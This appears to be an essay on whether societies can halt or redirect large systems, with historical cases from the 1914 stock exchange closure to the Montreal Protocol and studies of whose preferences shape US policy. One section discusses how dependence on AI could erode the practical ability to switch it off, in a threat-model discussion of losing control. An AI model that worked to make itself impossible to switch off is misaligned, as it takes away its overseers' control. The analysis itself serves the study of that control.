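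Closing the banks was easier than reopening them, because depositors might start withdrawing their money again. The new law let the Federal Reserve issue extra currency against the banks' assets. Roosevelt also promised the regional Reserve Banks that he would ask Congress to cover any losses they made by lending freely. On 12 March he told the public on the radio that the reopened banks would be safe. Banks in the 12 cities with a Reserve Bank reopened first, on 13 March, and those in other large centres and in smaller towns followed over the next few days.

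Depositors queued to put their money back, and by the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of what they had withdrawn during the panic. Officials could not have inspected thousands of banks properly in a week, so Silber attributes the recovery mainly to an implied government guarantee of every deposit in a reopened bank. Newspapers reported this interpretation of the law at the time. But on 12 April, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion of deposits were still closed.

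### American airspace, 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all civilian takeoffs in the country. Soon after a third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37, it ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, an order officials had never given before. About 4,500 aircraft then landed without incident, according to the official commission on the attacks (quoted on the 911plus website). The FAA's early counts of the aircraft aloft ranged from 4,300 to 4,873, according to the trade publication AIN (2007).

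*Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account based on the FAA's records, reports that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16, about two and a half hours after the order. A chronology by AIN puts the last civilian landing at 14:07. Medical, military and police flights could continue with permission.

Air traffic is unusually easy to halt. Every flight has to land within hours, so when the United States closed its airspace, controllers and pilots needed no new skills, only a different airport. Flights over the ocean were harder, because some no longer had enough fuel to turn back. The American halt therefore depended partly on runways in Canada, where about 235 international flights landed, according to Transport Geography's *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001*.

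Restarting flights took longer than stopping them. Thousands of aircraft and their crews were in the wrong places, and each airport had to show that it met new security rules. On 13 September the FAA published a first list of 52 approved airports, which grew to at least 200 within three hours. Airlines could fly again from 11:00 that day, but by 16:30 only 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. Officials also allowed private flying that morning but withdrew permission almost at once, after the FBI and the CIA objected. A week after the attacks, most private pilots still could not fly without a formal flight plan, and Washington's Reagan National Airport was still closed.

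### The lockdowns of 2020

In 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders and told billions of people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Carbon dioxide emissions give a rough, indirect measure of how much of the world's activity this stopped, since most transport and industry burn fossil fuel. Le Quéré, Jackson and colleagues estimated the change in emissions in *Temporary reduction in daily global CO2 emissions during the COVID-19 forced confinement* (2020). They graded the lockdowns in 69 countries by severity, used traffic counts, electricity demand and similar data to estimate how far each grade reduced activity in six sectors, and applied those reductions to each sector's normal emissions.

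Global emissions were lowest on 7 April 2020, 27 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They were 17 percent below the 2019 average, with a likely range of 11 to 25 percent, and at about the level of 2006. Le Quéré and colleagues later put the fall for the whole of 2020 at 7 percent.

Emissions fell by 60 percent in aviation and 36 percent in road and other surface transport, but by only 7 percent in power stations, and they rose slightly in homes. Governments had halted travel and gatherings but deliberately kept electricity, water and food supplies running, which allowed people to stay at home for weeks.

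The 17 percent figure is a poor guide to how much of an economy governments could halt if they wanted to. Governments were trying to reduce contact between people, and office workers still use electricity when they work from home. The figure is better evidence of how much activity societies protect even in an emergency.

### How the four halts compare

The third measure, endurance, is how long a halt could have lasted, which we can't observe directly from history. The table shows how long each halt lasted, which is a minimum for its endurance.

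| System | Time to halt | Share halted | How long it lasted | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange, 1914 | Minutes | All trading on the floor, though some moved to New Street | 17 weeks for bonds, 19 for the first stocks | 17 days from the first bonds to all stocks, with price limits for another 15 weeks |
| US banks, 1933 | Less than a day for the national order | Almost all banking | 7 days | Several days for most banks, but 4,215 were still closed after a month |
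| US airspace, 2001 | 2.5 to 4.5 hours | All civilian flights except emergency and police flights | About 2 days for airlines | Days for airlines, more than a week for some private flying |
| World economy, 2020 | About 4 weeks from the declaration of a pandemic to the low point | 17 percent of daily carbon dioxide emissions | Weeks or months, depending on the country | About 6 weeks for coal use in Chinese industry, much longer for aviation |

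The authorities ended a halt sooner when it began to hurt people sooner. The exchange stayed closed so long because most people could live without it, and those who couldn't could trade on New Street. People needed the banks much more, and while the banks were closed they had only the cash in their pockets and whatever credit shopkeepers would give. Closing the banks for 19 weeks would have been ruinous. When flights stopped for two days in September 2001, most travellers could wait or go by car or train.

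All four halts also relied on people's cooperation. Newspapers agreed not to print New Street's prices, and depositors brought their cash back. Police could not have kept billions of people at home by force. In each case most people understood the danger, and they would probably have been less patient with a halt meant to prevent a harm that nobody could see.

None of the halts began with a full restart plan. Stockpiles and substitutes gave officials time to work one out while the system was stopped. They then brought the system back in stages, starting with the parts least likely to fail. The exchange, for example, first resumed trading in stocks that few Europeans owned. Stopping a system is more dangerous if people can't restart it in parts.

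These cases probably make halting look easier than it is, because leaders seldom try to stop a system when they expect the consequences to be unbearable. Halting an electric grid would be much harder, because users have little stored electricity and few substitutes for it. After the 2025 blackout, operators in Spain needed about 16 hours to restore the transmission grid, even with help from neighbouring countries.

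### The German mobilisation of August 1914

The day after the New York exchange closed, the German emperor, Wilhelm II, tried to redirect a much larger system and failed. At 5 pm on 1 August 1914 he ordered his army to mobilise. The war plan sent seven of Germany's eight armies west, through Belgium and Luxembourg, to defeat France before turning on Russia. Each army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 280 trains, according to HistoryNet.

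A telegram then arrived from the German ambassador in London, apparently promising that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to march the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to plan and the troops would arrive as an armed crowd with no supplies. Wilhelm answered that Moltke's uncle, a famous field marshal, "would have given me a different answer".

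As a compromise, they agreed that the army would complete its deployment in the west and that Moltke could then move part of it east. Wilhelm also stopped one part of the plan immediately by ordering a division not to enter Luxembourg. Moltke refused to sign the written confirmation of that order. At about 11 pm, Wilhelm learned from a telegram from the British king that the ambassador had misunderstood, and he let the original plan go ahead.

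Nearly all of this comes from Moltke, who wrote it down that November after Wilhelm had dismissed him. His widow published the account after the war. The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923) noted that he may have misremembered at least one point, a proposal to demand two French fortresses as a guarantee.

In 1925 Hermann von Staab, a railway specialist on the General Staff, published a book arguing that Moltke was wrong about what the railways could do. Staab calculated that they could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. HistoryNet reports that the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year and that Moltke never asked them whether the move was possible.

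Staab's timetable weakens Moltke's claim but doesn't refute it. Staab wrote it eleven years later, partly to defend his department's reputation, and nobody ever tested it. It also covered only four armies, while Wilhelm had asked about the whole army. France was a difficulty as well as the trains, because it had begun to mobilise the same afternoon and Moltke did not believe it would stand by while Germany fought Russia. Germany had once had a detailed plan for sending most of its army east, but the General Staff stopped updating it in 1913, so Moltke would have had a plan to work from if Wilhelm had asked two years earlier.

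As supreme commander, Wilhelm clearly had formal control, and he halted the division outside Luxembourg with one message. But he had no other plan to switch to and no second opinion on the consequences of switching. He asked only Moltke, whose life's work was the plan Wilhelm wanted to abandon. Moltke's own compromise suggests that "impossible" meant something closer to "impossible without a delay of some weeks". A leader who can't check such a claim may give up control that they could still use.

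### Whether AI could become too costly to switch off

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that societies could lose the ability to halt AI even if no AI system resists. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that don't, so the others would have to follow. As business sped up, people would need still more AI to keep up and would gradually lose the skills to take over again. Eventually, essential services would be unable to run without AI. The paper compares AI at that point to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs", and calls this dependence irreversible entanglement.

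This is a forecast, and the paper offers no measurements to support it. So far, halts of AI systems, including several in 2026, have not cut off anything as vital as electricity or food. But the mechanism is consistent with the historical halts. People could bear those halts to the extent that they had stocks and substitutes, both of which tend to shrink as dependence grows.

Suppose a food distributor hands the planning of its orders and deliveries to an AI system, and its shops hold four days' stock. In the first year, the company's human planners can do 60 percent of the work by hand. If the company switches the AI off, the stock only has to cover the other 40 percent, so it lasts 4/0.4 = 10 days. Five years later, most of the planners have left and the rest can do only 10 percent of the work, so the stock lasts 4/0.9 days, or about four and a half. If engineers need a week to find and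 fix a fault, the company can switch the system off in the first year without the shops running out, but not in the sixth. The company has lost usable control, although the off switch still works and its formal control is intact.

This could happen without any manager intending it. Idle planners cost money every year, and a company that keeps them benefits only when it needs to halt the system. Part of that benefit would go to others, such as customers who would otherwise go hungry. Competing companies will therefore probably keep less spare capacity than society would want, unless a regulator requires more.

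The word "irreversible" overstates the evidence. Before 1914 Wall Street would have called a long closure of the exchange impossible, but it turned out to be merely expensive. Dependence can also fall if people rebuild their stocks and skills, though that takes time they may not have in an emergency. The comparison with power grids is also less bleak than it sounds, because operators regularly cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. In October 2019 a Californian utility cut power to more than 700,000 customers to avoid starting wildfires. Operators can do this because engineers built grids in sections that can be disconnected separately. People could halt AI in the same way only if its builders had made it possible to switch off one service without bringing down the others.

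Rivalry between states is a harder obstacle to halting a system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could not remove AI from its armed forces without leaving them weaker than an opponent's. Moltke raised much the same objection when he warned that Germany would have a mobilised France at its back. The New York exchange did not face this problem when it closed in 1914, because the London, Paris and Berlin exchanges had already closed.

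## Redirecting a system over decades

Redirecting a system changes what it does or how people build it. A temporary halt usually leaves the system's design unchanged. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened in 1914, for example, it was the same kind of market as before.

Redirecting a system also differs from regulating it daily, so a society can run a system very precisely and still be unable to change its course. A control room can hold a grid at 50 Hz whether the electricity comes from coal, uranium or sunlight, but doing this well brings the country no closer to changing fuels. To change fuels, the country has to replace power stations that can last 40 years and retrain the people who run them.

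### Why old systems are harder to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do know, other things depend on the technology and "control has become costly and slow". He concluded that because forecasts are so often wrong, people should prefer technologies they can still change easily after a mistake.

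Leaded petrol fits this pattern fairly well. American companies began selling it in 1923 because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. By the 1960s, when scientists had measured how far the lead had spread, refiners and carmakers had spent decades designing their products around it. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because there was some early evidence of harm. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and several doctors warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public. But a government committee found no good grounds for a ban in 1926. Companies could sell leaded petrol without proving it was safe, which left the doctors to prove the danger.

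The American historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electricity networks grew, put more weight on organisations. He argued that large systems acquire technological momentum. Society shapes a system while it is young, but the system increasingly shapes society as it gains trained specialists, expensive machinery and companies that need to keep both busy. In the First World War, for example, engineers at the German chemical company BASF used hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia for explosives. After the war, the company looked for other uses for their skills, and they eventually made petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than imported fuel, and in 1933 BASF's parent company, IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. Hughes thought systems with momentum could still change, but only with a strong push.

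The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur explained how a system can become hard to change even without powerful organisations. In what they call path dependence, the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Half the buyers value A at 8 and B at 5, and the other half value A at 5 and B at 8. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later, perhaps because more shops will repair it. If A has n more buyers than B, then for someone who started out preferring B:

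value of A − value of B = (5 − 8) + 0.1n = 0.1n − 3

Once A's lead passes 30, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. If buyers arrive in random order, the lead drifts up and down until one technology is more than 30 ahead, so the winner depends on chance. Delay also makes it more expensive for a government to change the outcome. To make a buyer who prefers A choose B, it must pay more than 3 + 0.1n, where n is A's lead. This threshold is 3 at the start, 13 when A leads by 100 and 103 when it leads by 1,000.

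David's famous example was the QWERTY keyboard. He argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it even though the Dvorak layout, patented in 1936, was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak was weak. The US Navy test that favoured it was badly controlled, and August Dvorak may have been involved in running it. In a government test in 1956, experienced typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than typists who practised more on QWERTY.

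The objection is a good one. If switching would cost more than it gained, a society that keeps its old keyboard has not failed to control anything. Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win, but not how often this happens. Pollution is different because much of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the technology. For example, drivers may all be content with leaded petrol even though it harms other people's children.

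### Changes that worked

Governments have nevertheless redirected some large systems. The table gives the time from the main decision to the effect.

| Change | Decision | Effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish traffic moves to the right | 1963 | 1967 | 4 |
| Electricity reaches more than nine in ten American farms | 1935 | Mid-1950s | About 20 |
| The United States ends leaded petrol for road vehicles | 1973 | 1996 | 23 |
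| The whole world ends leaded petrol for road vehicles | 1973 (first US limits) | 2021 | 48 |
| Countries largely end production of the main ozone-destroying gases | 1987 | 2010 | 23 |
| Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level | 1987 | About 2066 (projected) | 79 |

Sweden's change was the quickest. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 percent of voters chose to keep driving on the left, but in 1963 parliament decided to switch to the right. Drivers in Norway and Finland already kept to the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Crews prepared about 360,000 road signs. At 4:50 am on Sunday 3 September 1967, the few vehicles allowed on the roads stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until 5:00 to drive on. Road deaths fell from about 1,300 in 1966 to under 1,100 in 1967, but within two years they were almost back to the old level, probably because drivers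 had stopped being so careful.

This is unusually clear evidence of control, because the change was not inevitable. No Swedish driver could have safely switched sides alone, and parliament was not following an existing trend towards driving on the right.

Rural electrification is a less clear case. In 1935, when Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, only about one American farm in nine had electricity. Private utilities thought lines to scattered farms would be unprofitable. The agency lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up, and its engineers designed simpler lines that cost much less per mile. By 1950, nearly four in five farms had electricity. Most city homes already had it in 1930, so farms would probably have got it eventually. Private companies also connected many farms, sometimes to keep the cooperatives out. The government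 mainly brought the change forward, perhaps by a decade or more.

The United States began phasing out leaded petrol partly to protect catalytic converters, which carmakers needed from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. It also began to limit the lead in ordinary petrol, tightened the limit sharply in 1985 and 1986, and let refiners that cut lead early sell credits to slower ones. Average blood lead in young American children fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and around 1990, though some of the fall came from food companies giving up lead solder in cans. Lead was a cheap way to improve fuel, so refiners had little reason to abandon it without regulation. More than 100 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign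 against it. Algeria was the last to stop, in 2021.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses grew, and total production was rising again by 1980. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

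The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Governments strengthened it repeatedly, and rich countries paid poorer ones to comply. The treaty was a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma because governments acted before the science was settled and built in regular reviews. It works as a control loop with a cycle of several years. Scientists measure the gases and the ozone, experts assess the results every four years, and governments then change the rules.

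Countries have phased out over 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls, according to The Earth & I, an online magazine. Ozone has responded much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries and also leak from old equipment. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that average ozone outside the polar regions was still 2 percent below its 1964–1980 level in 2017–2020 and was rising by about 0.3 percent a decade. If current policies continue, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full report of the next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment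 of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The hole's size varies so widely from year to year that a single year is weak evidence of this trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak loss of ozone more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. The 2026 hole covered an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

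Compliance with the treaty has also been imperfect. After 2012, atmospheric levels of one important gas, CFC-11, began to fall more slowly than scientists expected, even though countries were reporting almost no production. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes how researchers traced part of the new emissions to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and Chinese authorities acted. Governments needed independent measurements to find the problem because their own production reports could not have revealed it.

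The treaty also allows some leaks. It exempts gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. On their previous course, they would have added 0.28 to 0.44 °C of warming by 2100. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs under the same treaty, which should limit the warming from them to about 0.04 °C. They could correct the mistake fairly easily because they already had the institutions to do it.

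### What would have happened anyway

The fall in CFCs doesn't by itself show how much the treaty achieved. Suppose a country's emissions of a pollutant fall from 100 to 80 units in the ten years after a new law. If they would have fallen to 85 anyway, the law lowered them by 5 units. If they would have risen to 130, it lowered them by 50. Measurements can't show which of these is true, because nobody can observe the country without the law.

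Researchers who study the "world avoided" by the Montreal Protocol assume how production of ozone-destroying gases would have grown without controls, then use a model of the atmosphere to calculate how much ozone the gases would have destroyed. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, assumed that nobody noticed the danger in 1974 and that production grew by 3 percent a year after that. In their simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. In 2065, the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington would burn pale skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

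Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, calculated what would have happened without the protocol from 1987 to 2013, using the 3 percent growth and the real weather of each year. The Antarctic hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013, and a similar hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. That year, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn would have been 8 to 12 percent stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand and over 14 percent stronger in Britain.

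These are better estimates of the treaty's own effect. The simulation that starts in 1974 also removes Molina and Rowland's warning and the spray can bans that followed, so it measures the combined effect of the science and the treaty. It also assumes that governments would do nothing for decades while the ozone layer collapsed, which Chipperfield and colleagues consider quite unlikely.

The atmospheric step is fairly reliable. When Chipperfield and colleagues put the real emissions into their model, it closely reproduced the ozone that satellites had measured. Newman and colleagues list several limits of their own model, including ocean temperatures that could not respond to the extra CFCs, but a second, very different model gave similar results.

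Nobody can test the assumed path of production in the same way. The assumed growth of 3 percent a year is modest compared with the 3.7 to 4 percent of the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*. But small differences in growth compound, and chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have reached 9 parts per billion in about 2002, 2019 or 2030, depending on the study. In reality, chlorine at the surface peaked at about 3.6 parts per billion in 1993.

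In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) estimated how CFC production rose with income in about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, then extended the pattern. They projected that without the treaty, production would have tripled in fifty years. That is about 2.2 percent growth a year, whereas 3 percent would have multiplied production by 4.4. Production started to fall only once income reached about $16,000 a person in 1986 dollars, so most of the growth would have come from poorer countries.

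Some economists doubt that the treaty caused even the cuts that happened. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in cuts in the late 1980s. They concluded that the treaty may simply have recorded cuts that suited the countries anyway. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, replied that many of their figures were estimates, which overstated the cuts and probably created a false link with income. When Wagner used the data that countries had reported to the United Nations, the relationship between income and cuts was no longer linear. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their data as the information policymakers had at the time.

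Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their result covers only the first cuts. It doesn't explain why countries that Swanson and Mason estimated were far too poor to give up CFCs later gave them up almost completely. The treaty probably caused most of that reduction, although the exact size of the reduction depends on an assumption about growth.

Weather alone can improve the ozone layer for a decade, so its recovery doesn't by itself show that the fall in CFCs is the cause. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in ozone at each height and in each month with the pattern that models predict from falling CFCs. The observed and predicted patterns have matched well since 2005, and natural variation alone would be unlikely to produce that match.

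### Fossil fuels since 1992

Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol, to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a safe level. The world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels that year. It will emit 38.2 billion in 2026, about 70 percent more, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), an annual accounting by an international team of scientists.

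Fossil carbon dioxide emissions are projected to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. The conflict in Iran probably caused much of the fall by cutting oil use, so it isn't good evidence of steering. The much larger fall of 2020 didn't last, because the lockdowns didn't change the world's power stations or cars. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026.

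Rich countries as a group did meet one early goal, which was to bring their emissions back to the 1990 level by 2000. But this was mainly because industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc, while emissions from most other rich countries had risen. Judging the convention by the total alone would therefore credit it with reductions caused by economic collapse.

Even so, policy has helped change the course of emissions. Global Carbon Budget reports that total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before. At the earlier rate, they would now be about 15 percent higher. Part of the difference comes from slower growth in Chinese heavy industry, so policy doesn't explain all of it. But solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, and governments did much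 to make them cheap. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, and Chinese factories expanded with government support to supply the market. Each panel sold helped make the next one cheaper. In Arthur's model this process protects an established technology, but here it helped a newer one compete.

Individual countries have also redirected large parts of their energy systems. In 1974, after the first oil shock, France decided to build nuclear power stations on a large scale, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. The British government announced in 2015 that it would close the country's coal power stations within ten years, and the last one shut in September 2024. Both governments set a goal and reached it, although coal use was already declining in Britain. The world has slowed the growth of its emissions but does not yet control them.

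### Conditions for success

CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels. A small number of chemical companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Regulators could watch a few dozen factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators. A few companies also dominated the market for lead additives. Fossil fuels come from thousands of companies, and many governments depend on the revenue.

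Substitutes mattered at least as much. Chemical companies could develop replacements for most uses of CFCs within a few years, and most people barely noticed when the gas in their refrigerator changed. Refiners could improve petrol without lead for a few cents a gallon. In 1992, most uses of fossil fuels had no cheap substitute. Emissions are now falling in some of the places where solar panels and electric cars have become competitive, which suggests that the lack of cheap substitutes was a large part of the problem.

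Visible harm helps start a change. Satellite images of the ozone hole were easy to understand, and people feared skin cancer. The harm from lead was invisible until doctors tested children's blood. Climate change does its worst damage decades after the emissions, often in other countries, so voters have less reason to accept costs now.

It can also help if the costs fall on a few companies, because a government can compensate or regulate them more easily than a whole population. But those companies have more reason to organise against the change. Lead producers fought rules on lead in court for years. DuPont at first resisted controls on CFCs too, but it supported an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Concentrated costs probably help most when the companies that bear them can also profit from the change.

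None of these conditions is strictly necessary. Sweden switched to driving on the right even though driving on the left did little visible harm and every driver had to change. It did have one authority that could set a date for everyone.

The cases here can't show how often societies succeed, because most are famous because they succeeded. Suppose governments try to redirect 100 systems and succeed with 20. If historians write about 18 of the successes but only 8 of the failures, a reader will see a success rate of 69 percent (18 of 26) when the true rate is 20 percent. The same bias affects the list of conditions for success, since forgotten failures may also have had few producers and good substitutes.

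The United States offers two less celebrated examples. In 1975, Congress made it national policy to increase the use of metric units, which already worked well in most other countries. But conversion was voluntary and had no deadline, and Ronald Reagan abolished the board in charge of it in 1982. American road signs still give distances in miles. In November 1973, Richard Nixon set a goal of meeting the country's energy needs without foreign sources by 1980. Oil imports were higher in 1977 than when he spoke. The country first exported more petroleum than it imported over a full year in 2020, mainly because of a boom in shale drilling that nobody had planned in 1973.

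## Who holds the control: officials, majorities and the people a system needs

When Sweden's parliament moved traffic to the right, it went against the result of an earlier referendum. Sweden controlled which side of the road its people drove on, but parliament held that control and the majority didn't. "Human control" of a system can mean at least three things:

- Control by someone: some person or group controls the system, whether or not anyone else has a say. China's hold over rare-earth exports is an example.
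- Control by a majority: what most people in a stated population want from the system reliably happens, and happens because they want it.
- Control by humanity as a whole: everyone the system affects has a say in its goals, through some joint process, and those goals are reliably met.

A few people, rather than humanity as a whole, control nuclear weapons. An American president can order a launch alone, and no other official has the legal power to veto it. American voters choose the president, but they have never voted on whether to build or use the weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined it.

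A majority may also have no consistent goal, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose a town can spend its money on roads, schools or a tax cut, and three equal groups of voters rank these differently. The first prefers roads, then schools, then the tax cut. The second prefers schools, then the tax cut, then roads. The third prefers the tax cut, then roads, then schools. Two-thirds of voters prefer roads to schools, two-thirds prefer schools to the tax cut, and two-thirds prefer the tax cut to roads. Whichever option the town picks, two-thirds of voters would prefer a particular alternative. If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

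### Do American majorities get their way?

Public policy, which Mueller calls third-order control, is the main way people can deliberately change systems that nobody runs, so it matters whose wishes it follows. The best-known study of this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that each asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and recorded the positions of 43 interest groups. They checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did in 588 cases, or 33 percent.

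The table gives their main results, which Bashir (2015) reprints in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. A higher number means policy followed the group's preferences more closely.

| Group | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's model, average citizens seem to have a good deal of influence over policy when considered alone, but almost none once economic elites and interest groups are included. Gilens and Page estimated that a policy change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if a fifth of the elites favoured it and about a 45 percent chance if four-fifths did.

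Average citizens still got many of the policies they wanted, because elites usually wanted the same ones. The political scientist Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where the two groups' levels of support differed, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had represented only the middle class. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. If average citizens get the policies they want only because elites happen to want them too, average citizens don't control policy.

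Other researchers have found a much smaller gap in the same data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, report that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the results were:

| | Change made | Change not made |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich against | 20 | 58 |

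The rich got their way 98 times (40 + 58), or 53 percent, and the middle 87 times, or 47 percent. These totals slightly understate the advantage of the rich, because the rich were more often the side that wanted a change, and the government made only about 32 percent of the 185 changes. If it had ignored both groups and made changes at the same rate, the rich would have won only about 87 times. They won about 11 more than that, so they had an advantage but did not dominate.

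Gilens and Page's model may also understate the influence of ordinary people. The preferences of the two income groups are so similar (a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error) that their effects are hard to separate. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as elites. In more than 20 percent of trials, the method estimated the citizens' influence at essentially zero. Gilens disputed these simulations in a 2016 reply.

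The newest reanalysis concerns an earlier method that gave Gilens similar results. Gilens had looked only at policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these, policy seemed to follow the rich (0.46) and ignore the poor (0.02). Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this selection produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. For example, suppose there are four equally large sets of policies:

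| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Rich | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Among the policies that the rich like more than the poor do, a policy with 30 points more support from the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. The same is true among the policies that the poor like more. But if we combine the two groups, the government adopts 30 percent of policies whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of the poor support them, so the poor seem to have no influence and the rich seem to have more influence than they really have.

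Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, and Gilens' method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost exactly what Gilens had found. Correcting for the paradox gave the two groups about equal influence in the real data, but that doesn't prove their influence is equal. When Enns simulated politicians who ignored the poor completely, the corrected method still found that policy followed the poor, because their preferences are so similar to those of the rich. The data therefore can't show whose preferences count, though they do show that policy follows the public as a whole at least as closely as it follows business groups.

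In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Enns' point about method but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, because policies that the rich like more than the poor do are still more likely to pass. Enns replies that this isn't always an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. If the 11-point gap made the cut more likely, most of the affluent were worse off, because they didn't support it. The data also contain no evidence about billionaires, since two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could have a family income at the 90th percentile.

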